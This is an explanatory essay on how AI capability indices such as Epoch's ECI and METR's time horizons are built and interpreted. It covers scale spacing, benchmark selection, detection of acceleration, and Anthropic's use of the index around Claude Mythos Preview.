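Cybersecurity shows how much a general index can miss. Epoch AI's general collection contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI gathered about fifteen for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and fitted a separate index to them. The analysis was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. On this index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months),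 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The result depended heavily on two recent benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked about equal on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them, partly because both models were close to the maximum score. Some of those results also came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later, were not yet saturated, and showed a large gap between the models.

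Even within cybersecurity, a single index covers only part of the field. Most of the fifteen benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Other evidence on that skill was mixed. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May, but a surge in spending on finding them could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

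*Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI computes an index for one subject. Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from a joint fit to all the benchmarks and re-estimates each model's capability from that subject's tests alone. It then rescales the results to match the general index, so every subject appears to advance at the same overall pace. Such an index can show that one model has jumped ahead, or that a developer is unusually strong in a subject, as in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), but it cannot show which subject is advancing fastest over the long run. A seven-month lead on the cyber trend therefore does not mean that hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities.

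Having many benchmarks does not make it easier for a developer to choose among them. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, most of these benchmarks were too easy for the model, and different reasonable selections could emphasise or play down its strengths.

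### How far one number can be trusted

The main argument for combining benchmarks into one number is that this number predicts most benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues' fit explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The correlation between categories should have been far lower if the subjects were largely unrelated.

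Some of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's ability in each subject is its general capability plus a subject-specific part with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across models, their abilities in two subjects have a correlation of 0.90. If the models were released around the same time and their general capability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the models are just as specialised. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks spanning many years tend to show higher correlations. Some of its pairs also had only five models in common, and with so few, a correlation of 0.73 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

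The index is therefore most reliable for comparing models whose scores are far apart. GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than the original GPT-4, while the gap between reported and unreported benchmarks was equivalent to about three points, so no plausible choice among existing benchmarks would reverse the order of the two models. The average rate of progress is also reasonably reliable for the kinds of tasks in the collection. If Ho and colleagues' random subsets are a fair guide, the choice of benchmarks changes that rate by no more than about a fifth in either direction.

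The ranking of closely matched models can depend on which benchmarks are included. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or five ECI points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the typical error of ten percentage points in a predicted score corresponds to four ECI points. Using eight benchmarks would reduce this to about 1.4 points if the errors were independent. But a model that is unusually good at programming will beat its predicted score on every programming test in the collection, so those errors do not cancel. Adding more programming tests would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

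## Whether the units of the index are equal in size

Even with an ideal collection of benchmarks, a straight trend line would show steady progress only if every point on the index represented the same amount of improvement. Statisticians call a scale with equal units an interval scale. Celsius is one, since the step from 20° to 30° is as large as the step from 70° to 80°. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, a better number means a better performance, but the gap between first and second may be much larger than the gap between second and third. Anyone who uses the index to measure the speed of progress is treating it as an interval scale.

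### Different spacing, identical scores

Suppose that the best model starts at 130 and the frontier rises by 10 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 in the third. Progress seems to have doubled in speed in the third year. If every point above 150 counts as half a point instead, the last model's score falls from 170 to 160, and the frontier rises by 10 points every year.

The index can be rescaled so that each new point above 150 covers two old ones, without changing the predicted benchmark scores. For example, a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 on the old scale has a difficulty of 155 on the new one, and its curve is twice as steep above 150.

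| Capability on the old scale | Capability on the new scale | Expected score on both scales | Score if the new curve had to be logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 140 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 150 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 170 | 160 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The same trick works with any function f that always increases. Replace every capability C with f(C), and replace each benchmark's curve with

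G(x) = σ(α(f⁻¹(x) − D)),

where f⁻¹ undoes f. A model at f(C) then has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)), exactly as before. Benchmark scores alone therefore cannot favour one spacing over another, and a trend that is straight on one scale can bend upward or downward on another that fits equally well.

The analyst can choose between the scales by assuming that the new curve must also be logistic, with a slope of 0.2. The last column of the table shows that such a curve does not fit the scores of the two weakest models, so under this assumption their results are evidence against the new scale.

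### What fixes the spacing

Epoch AI's equation requires every benchmark to follow a logistic curve in the same capability variable, with only the curve's position and steepness varying between benchmarks. The capability scale therefore can't be stretched unevenly. Only its zero and unit size remain to be chosen, and the anchor models set both.

A point on the index then multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, where the odds are the ratio of its expected score to its expected shortfall from a perfect score. Ten points multiply the odds by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. These factors are the same whether the model starts at 120 or 160 on the index.

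For any one benchmark, the logistic assumption restricts almost nothing. If a benchmark's score is the share of its tasks that lie below a model's capability, an analyst can always stretch the capability scale until the difficulties of those tasks follow a logistic distribution. The stronger assumption is that the same stretch works for all benchmarks. Going from 50% to 73% then has to represent as much progress as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark tests visual puzzles, software bugs or science questions. Benchmark designers choose their mix of difficulties for their own purposes, so there is no obvious reason for the mixes to match.

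Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends this point into a wider objection. He compares the index with IQ. Classical IQ tests rank people by their total scores and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. He thinks the logistic curve likewise sets the size of the index's units by definition.

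### How far the data can test it

In chess, results did settle the choice of curve. Elo ratings originally assumed that players' performances followed a normal distribution. As Lewis recounts, weaker players beat stronger ones more often than that curve predicted, so chess ratings moved to the logistic curve, which allows more upsets. The two curves differ mainly in the tails, where one side nearly always wins, and the difference was visible because so many games had been played.

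AI benchmarks have far noisier tails. In Ho and colleagues' data, a clipped line fitted about as well as the logistic curve, and both had typical errors of ten percentage points. A gradual change in spacing is even harder to detect, because each benchmark covers only part of the scale.

Suppose the amount of capability represented by one index point doubles every 50 points. It would grow by roughly 65% between GPT-4, at about 126, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, so a trend that looks steady on the index would really have sped up by that much. On ARC-AGI, scores rise from 10% to 90% over about 21 index points. If a logistic curve on a scale stretched to account for the doubling matched the index's predictions at both ends of that range, it would differ from them by at most four percentage points in between, well within the typical error. On WeirdML, the same rise takes 55 index points, and the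 largest difference would be about ten percentage points.

Benchmarks whose scores rise gradually over a wide range of capability are the best place to look for unequal units. With results from dozens of models, a consistent ten-point gap between predicted and actual scores would stand out from the noise. Unequal units could cause that gap, but so could an uneven mix of easy and hard tasks, which also bends a benchmark's curve. Evidence against the scale would require many of these benchmarks to bend in the same direction at the same capability.

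Lewis expects that other reasonable curves would change small gaps between models but not the broad picture. To demonstrate this, he replaces each model's score with its rank and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between scores and ranks. However, two measures can correlate this strongly even when the relationship between them is clearly curved. The numbers from 1 to 100, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The order of the models could therefore be secure even if the trend through them is far from straight.

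A reader of the essay asked what test would count for or against its criticisms, and proposed refitting the index with other common curves to see whether the recent speed-up survived. Lewis guessed that it would survive, but said he would not take that as confirmation of the speed-up, whereas its disappearance would be strong evidence against it. It is reasonable to treat the two outcomes differently, because agreement among a few conventional curves leaves many unconventional ones untested, while a result that depends on an arbitrary choice among conventional curves deserves little trust.

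### The older dispute over school tests

Psychologists and education researchers have argued for decades about the spacing of ability scales. In a 1975 paper on the ability scale, Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, examined a common pattern in test data in which harder questions tended to have steeper curves. He showed that stretching the ability scale unevenly could remove this correlation, so the pattern might come from the scale rather than the questions.

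Lewis found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's data. Slopes rise with difficulty, and benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Without the penalty on large parameter values, the ratio is about two. He suspects that the newer tests put more weight on multi-step reasoning, at which newer models excel, so the scale now measures more of what those models do well. This could exaggerate the recent rise in the index.

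Lord's remedy would instead increase the estimate of recent progress. If slopes are 1.5 times as steep above a certain capability, counting each unit there as 1.5 units makes those slopes match the ones below. Recent progress would then look 1.5 times as fast as it does on the index. The same difference in slopes can therefore support a smaller or a larger estimate of recent progress, depending on whether the analyst attributes it to the choice of tests or to the spacing of the scale.

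The pattern may also arise because the slopes of very easy and very hard benchmarks are hard to estimate. Lewis points out that most models in the data score around 150, so most results on these benchmarks are near 100% or 0%. He had to look up some release dates himself, and he calls his analysis far from conclusive.

School tests show how much such choices can matter when researchers join different tests into one scale. In 2009 Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks built eight scales from the reading-test answers of Colorado pupils in grades 3 to 7, varying the item response model, the method of linking the grades and the method of estimating ability. The size of the pupils' growth depended on how far each combination stretched or compressed the scale, but on all eight scales growth slowed as pupils got older. The algebra covers every conceivable scale, but conclusions that only have to hold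 on the scales a researcher would seriously consider may be much stronger.

Comparisons between groups can be more sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose one pupil scores 20 and another 25 when they start school, and three years later they score 50 and 60. The gap has doubled from 5 points to 10. On a logarithmic scale it has shrunk, because the second pupil's lead has fallen from 25% to 20%. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2013) found this problem in American data on the gap in reading scores between Black and white children from kindergarten to third grade. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one national survey and greatly reduced it in another.

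An AI index has the same problem, with much less data. A test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

### Is a better scale possible?

Lewis sees no statistical way to make the index's units represent equal amounts of ability. If an analyst kept only benchmarks with equal slopes, a one-point gain would change the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark. The index would then measure success on benchmark questions in equal units, but a model's odds of answering those questions are not the same as its ability at mathematics or programming. For example, a model that beats another on 99.9% of programming problems is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming. The analyst could instead drop the logistic curve and assume only that more capable models score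 higher, an approach known as Mokken scaling. This needs far weaker assumptions about the data, but it only ranks the models and doesn't measure the distances between them.

Joel Michell, a long-standing critic of measurement in psychology, has pointed out that the distances item response theory puts between models come entirely from the gradual part of each question's curve. If every question had a strict threshold, so that all models above it succeeded and all models below it failed, the results would show only which models passed more questions. Lewis doubts that this invalidates the distances, since a gradual curve may carry real information about ability, but it does make the cause of the noise important. If models fail easy questions because of faulty test software, the width of the curve depends on the software as well as the models.

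People's impressions of models do not show whether the units are equal either. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the scale by comparison with familiar gaps between models, so that o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They estimate that this jump was possibly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had the impression that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations: the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and the estimates for early models are based on few results. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the method was never guaranteed to produce units that match anyone's sense of improvement.

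Readers responded mostly favourably to the essay, and one claimed that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another objected that Lewis makes temperature sound simpler than it is. Thermometers that use different materials can each seem linear and still disagree everywhere except at the two points where their makers calibrate them to match, and even on the Kelvin scale, degrees are not all equally hard to gain or lose. The objection also applies to the index, because its two anchor models are fixed points too, and agreement at those points does not guarantee agreement about the spacing elsewhere.

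Temperature is also the essay's most hopeful comparison. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, and scientists spent a long time using theory and instruments to improve each other before they had a temperature scale that did not depend on the liquid. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability. An arbitrary scale can still be useful if it predicts results that matter. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in an absurd transformation such as its 250th power. His standard for calling units equal is much stricter than forecasters need.

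### A scale tied to human time

One way to avoid an arbitrary scale is to measure difficulty outside the test. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), published before Lewis's essay, Lizka Vaintrob distrusts scores on mixed collections of tasks because a designer can bunch the tasks around any difficulty. She is less wary of natural metrics, such as METR's time horizon, which estimate a real-world quantity.

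METR's statistical model is

chance of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and α is a slope that can differ between models. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, it is 67% on a half-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 9% on a ten-hour task.

METR's time-horizon equation is almost the same as the index equation, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than inferring it from the models' scores. Nobody can count each hour above some level as half an hour without redefining the hour. The scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another.

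A time horizon is measured in units of time, but it still depends partly on the fitted curve. According to Lewis, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. He attributes this to METR's mixture of very short software actions and longer tasks, which probably need different slopes.

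The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast at maintaining METR's code as the people METR timed on the same tasks. If METR timed people who were twice as fast on every task, all horizons would halve, but the time the horizon takes to double would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the faster people's advantage varied with task length.

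### Straight on one scale, exponential on the other

Ho and colleagues tested how the two scales relate. They took a random 60% or so of the models in METR's data, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The line is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

in minutes, with C in the paper's original units. It explained 85% of the variation (R²) in log horizons. Single benchmarks usually did worse. The logit of a model's GPQA Diamond score explained 75%, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

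| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The second step is 14% larger than the first in capability units and about eight times as large in minutes. At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year, the horizon multiplies by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year. It therefore doubles about every four months, although Ho and colleagues give a figure of around five months in their main text. One doubling corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points.

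The same progress is therefore a straight line when plotted in capability units and an exponential curve when plotted in minutes, and neither chart is wrong. The two can give readers very different impressions, including of how large the uncertainty is. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, looks fairly narrow, but in their extrapolation to October 2028, the corresponding time horizons range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

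Minutes are a real unit, but equal numbers of minutes are unlikely to represent equal amounts of capability. METR's horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Lewis notes that if every minute counted the same, this one version update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. With the stricter 80% horizon, the update is 40% as large as all earlier progress. Part of the jump is noise, since these horizons have wide error bars, but any exponential trend has the same problem. If the horizon doubles every four months, the last four months always add as many minutes as all of previous history.

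On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings. One reason to prefer that scale, according to Lewis, is that the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, and differences in ability tend to multiply completion times. A doctoral student may finish a proof a thousand times faster than a child without having a thousand times the mathematical ability. The plain percentage of METR's tasks solved also rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling.

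The agreement between capability and log horizon is some evidence that the index's spacing is not a quirk of its own benchmarks. This evidence is limited because both methods use a logistic curve and depend heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers, and the fit involved only about 25 models. An R² of 0.85 is also compatible with a moderate bend in the relationship, and the claim that METR's log scale has equal units would still need a separate argument.

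Economic value might supply another outside scale, and Lewis considers it the least bad general summary of AI's effects. So far, it has been only loosely linked to time horizons. Horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the measured effect of AI on software engineers' speed in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Trends in money are also risky to extrapolate. One reader replied that Anthropic's revenue would match the rest of the world economy in about three years if it kept growing at its current pace.

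### What no rescaling can change

Applying any increasing function to the index keeps the models in the same order, so if GPT-5 is ahead of o3, it stays ahead. Rank cannot replace the score as a measure of the speed of progress, though, because it depends on how often developers release models. A hundred small upgrades raise the top rank by a hundred places, even if one large upgrade to the same final model would have raised it by only one.

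The delay between two developers is also the same on every scale, because it depends only on the dates when their models reach the same level, not on the distance between levels. If one developer's models reach 145 in March and another's reach it in November, the second developer trails by eight months. If it then reaches 155 only three months after the first, it is catching up.

A model's lead over the trend is less reliable because it depends on how the index spaces its scores. In the example with yearly gains of 10, 10 and 20, an analyst who extended the first two years' trend would have put the final model a year ahead of schedule. On the rescaled version, the same model arrived on time. The seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability also depends on spacing, because no earlier model had reached its level and the lead had to be estimated from the trend.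 Once competitors catch up, the lead can be measured by how long they took, which doesn't depend on the scale.

The amount of training compute needed to match an earlier model is another comparison at a fixed level. Ho and colleagues got their main estimate, a sixfold reduction each year, from a formula that makes capability linear in the logarithm of compute, so it does depend on the spacing of the units. They also compared models more directly, within narrow capability bands, each 0.3 units wide. This method depends much less on the spacing, but with only 6 to 12 models in each band, the estimated yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

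## How changes in the rate of progress are measured

If an analyst accepts the spacing of the index, the rate of progress is the slope of a line through the frontier models' scores over time. Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the frontier models released since 2023 and got 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Epoch AI's later figures are slightly higher, at about 15 points a year since April 2024 and 14 since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that, because the size of a point is arbitrary, only a comparison between two slopes can show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

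### The newest scores

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. By November, Astra's score was 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The small change in Astra's score makes a large difference to any rate measured over a short period. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and Astra came out 13 months later. The gain between them is 16 points a year if Astra scores 167, and 18 if it scores 169. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, the rate is 19 points a year.

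Epoch's new Bayesian fit may explain part of the change. It moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues give no revised rate, but the effect on the long-run trend is probably small. GPT-4 and Astra are about 43 points apart, so even moving each score one point in opposite directions would change the slope between them by only about 5%.

Fable 5.2 is harder to fit into the old trend. A line that starts at GPT-5 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 168 in November 2026, six points below Fable's score. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra, but they stress that it is a single data point. By 19 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable on the index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. A second model at the same level makes a fluke in Fable's test results less likely,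 but both models' scores would still be too high if the index overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks.

### A line with one bend

The usual test for a change of pace replaces the straight line with a line that may bend once:

C(t) = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

Capability rises by b per year before the breakpoint τ and by b + c per year after it. For each possible breakpoint, the analyst fits a, b and c by least squares, then keeps the breakpoint with the smallest squared error. The ratio (b + c)/b is how many times faster progress became, and it doesn't depend on which models anchor the scale.

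Ho and colleagues applied this method to their frontier models and found that progress sped up in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or from about 8 ECI points a year to 16, making progress 1.95 times as fast. The rate of 0.55 is therefore an average of a slower and a faster period. Similarly, the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to four in 2024.

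Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress to reasoning models, but the first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the fitted line. One possible explanation is that the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump, so a sudden jump in the data can appear as an earlier change in slope. Suppose the frontier rises by 10 points a year, apart from a single 5-point jump, and the data cover two years before the jump and one year after it. If models come out at an even pace, the best-fitting bent line has slopes of 10 and 14.4 points a year, and it bends six months before the jump. An analyst would report that progress had become 44% faster, although the yearly rate was the same before and after the jump.

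A jump raises the frontier once but leaves its pace of growth unchanged, while a steeper slope takes it further above the old trend every year. The two lead to very different forecasts, and telling them apart takes a good deal of data from after the change.

### Fast detection and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data, in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, 600 models were released at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and capability began to rise twice as fast at the start of 2027. The researchers turned these capabilities into scores on 30 benchmarks, fitted the index to the scores and looked for a change in how fast the frontier models' estimated capability rose.

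When progress sped up across all models, the detector caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That is plausible given the assumed noise, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05 units, or 1.2 ECI points. After three months at double the normal pace, the frontier is 3.3 points above the old trend, nearly three times that standard deviation.

Real frontier scores are less precise, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for Claude Fable 5. In the simulations, noise affected detection more than anything else. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Accelerations of four or eight times were hardly easier to detect than a doubling. The simulated benchmarks also overlap far more than real ones, so two to three months is optimistic.

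The more serious problem is that the method often detects accelerations that didn't happen. In simulations where the pace of progress never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, and choosing the breakpoint that fits best can make a run of scores that are high by chance look like an acceleration.

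An alarm from such a detector is weak evidence of an acceleration. Suppose the detector never misses a real doubling in the speed of progress, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that one has recently happened. After an alarm, that chance rises to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that better statistical techniques could reduce false alarms.

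The 2024 estimate of 1.95 was just below the rule's threshold of 2, so it did not count as an alarm. This matters little, because a threshold of 2 misses half of all real doublings if estimates scatter evenly around the true ratio. Agreement with other data and methods is a better test of whether the pace changed in 2024.

### Records, luck and the number of releases

Analysts draw the trend through models that set a record, which biases it upward because a model is more likely to set a record when the error in its score is positive. Suppose developers keep releasing models with a true capability of exactly 150, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 153 on average among the first ten models and about 155 among the first hundred, even though capability has not changed.

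Real progress limits this drift, because better models soon overtake a lucky score. Suppose instead that the true frontier rises by 14 points a year and every new model is at the frontier when released. If ten models a year appear at random dates, the record is on average about half a point below the true frontier, because the model that set it is usually some weeks old. With forty releases a year, the record is on average about 1.6 points above the true frontier. If releases rose from ten to forty a year over two years, this would add about one point a year, or 7%, to the measured rate. That is worth correcting, but it is far too small to double the measured rate.

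About half of this effect would remain even if every score were perfectly accurate. With ten releases a year, the best available model lags 1.4 points behind what developers can build, and with forty the lag shrinks to 0.35. As releases become more frequent, the best available model therefore gains about one extra point, which looks like faster progress even though developers are improving their models at the same pace.

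The bias also grows when scores become less certain. GPT-5.1's 90% interval was 2.3 points wide, about a third the width of Claude Fable 5's. If five equally good models have independent errors, the highest of their scores is too high by an average of 0.8 points at GPT-5.1's level of uncertainty and 2.3 points at Fable 5's. The extra 1.5 points would make the latest part of the trend look steeper. The real effect is probably smaller because frontier models' errors are correlated, and an error that raises all five scores equally does not change which is highest.

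Errors can also keep a model off the trend line. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later the same month and did not set a record. This leaves a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 did advance the frontier and was wrongly excluded from a line drawn through record-setting models.

### Testing a trend on later models

A trend that fits the past may still predict the future badly. To test this, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of frontier models released by the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The models that followed did slightly better than the line predicted. Those that set records were all reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

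The researchers chose that date because it was just before reasoning models arrived, so the test shows how a straight line performs at a bad moment. It is little help in estimating the typical error, which requires an analyst to repeat the test from many starting dates and compare the straight line with other curves.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* does both. It covers four measures of capability. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 by adding a result for GPT-3.5. The second is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the other two for the purpose, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a later version of the machine-learning test. Both of these indices use results on individual questions instead of benchmark averages, and the WeirdML index also corrects for guessing and for questions on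 which a perfect score is impossible.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the time since the first model in the data, and the other letters are numbers that the fit estimates.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Each group has its own constant rate and starting level |
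| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one breakpoint | It changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | It grows by the same percentage every year |
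| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models and measured how far its predictions were from the later ones, because comparing the curves on the data used to fit them would favor the more flexible ones. It then added one more observation to the early group and repeated the process. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first group ended in June 2024. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

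Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the general index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage, and their scores also rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. By this analysis, the bend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 combines a jump with a steeper slope.

Epoch also checked whether frequent releases could explain the result by preparing each dataset in four ways. The simplest uses only record-setting models, as most earlier analyses did. The second uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which removes the bias from selecting records. The other two assign a value to every day, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight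 line treats progress as gradual, so a burst of small releases no longer looks faster than one large release that reaches the same level. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger than a single bent line could provide, but it is weaker on what kind of acceleration took place. Several curves that bend upward did almost as well as the reasoning split. To compare them, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI concludes that the data cannot determine a precise growth rate. This matters a great deal for forecasts, since two of the leading possibilities may be a faster but steady trend and one that keeps getting steeper.

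Two features of the test favour its conclusion. First, Epoch chose the reasoning split in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for them, so testing on later data did not remove all the benefit of hindsight. Second, only the piecewise line and the reasoning split could have captured a slowdown, because Epoch restricted the other curves to constant or rising rates.

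### No acceleration on WeirdML

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may be responsible. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in the conditions under which developers have recently trained their models. WeirdML also has only about twelve months of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress could easily go unnoticed.

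This result is too weak to show that progress on such tasks stayed steady. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have openly prioritized them. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures. This warning is worth taking seriously because only one measure falls outside the usual testing conditions, and it showed no change.

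### Anthropic's version of the index

In April 2026 Anthropic began tracking its own rate of progress with a private version of the index. It described the method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI automation roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. If the index shows no acceleration, Anthropic can be fairly confident that AI has not caused one, but if the index does show an acceleration, the company still has to determine the cause.

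Anthropic used about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. Most of its benchmarks were internal, and few were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was very uncertain. To measure the trend, Anthropic used the best-performing setting of each of its own models and dropped any model that did not advance the company's frontier.

Ho and colleagues estimated the breakpoint from the data. Anthropic placed it at each of the three previous frontier models and divided the slope after it by the slope before it, which gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the slope after it depends almost entirely on the difference between the two models' scores. An error of 2 points in either score changes the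 slope between them by 12 points a year, which is nearly the normal rate of progress.

Anthropic tested how much the result depended on its data. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. In another check, it recreated the index at each earlier release using only the data available at the time, because the index may overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. This could make every new model seem to break the trend until more results arrive. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and the method.

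The company gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI:

- The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence. It gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish it, so the public cannot check the claim.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed. Any help from AI would have come from earlier models, while the decision at hand was about Mythos Preview.
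- In a staff survey, people estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would rise by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as large a productivity gain.
- Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

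The productivity argument depends on how strongly the rate of progress responds to researchers' output. If the rate is proportional to a power of that output, and doubling it takes a 40-fold gain in output, the power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. If the power were 0.5, the same gain would double the rate. The public also has little means of checking the estimate of this power.

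### Later system cards

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

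At that stage, Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump. But Opus 4.7 did not change Anthropic's slope ratio, because the ratio uses only frontier models, meaning those that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. Even if a developer's next five models all returned to the old trend line, the ratio would stay the same as long as they scored below the latest record.

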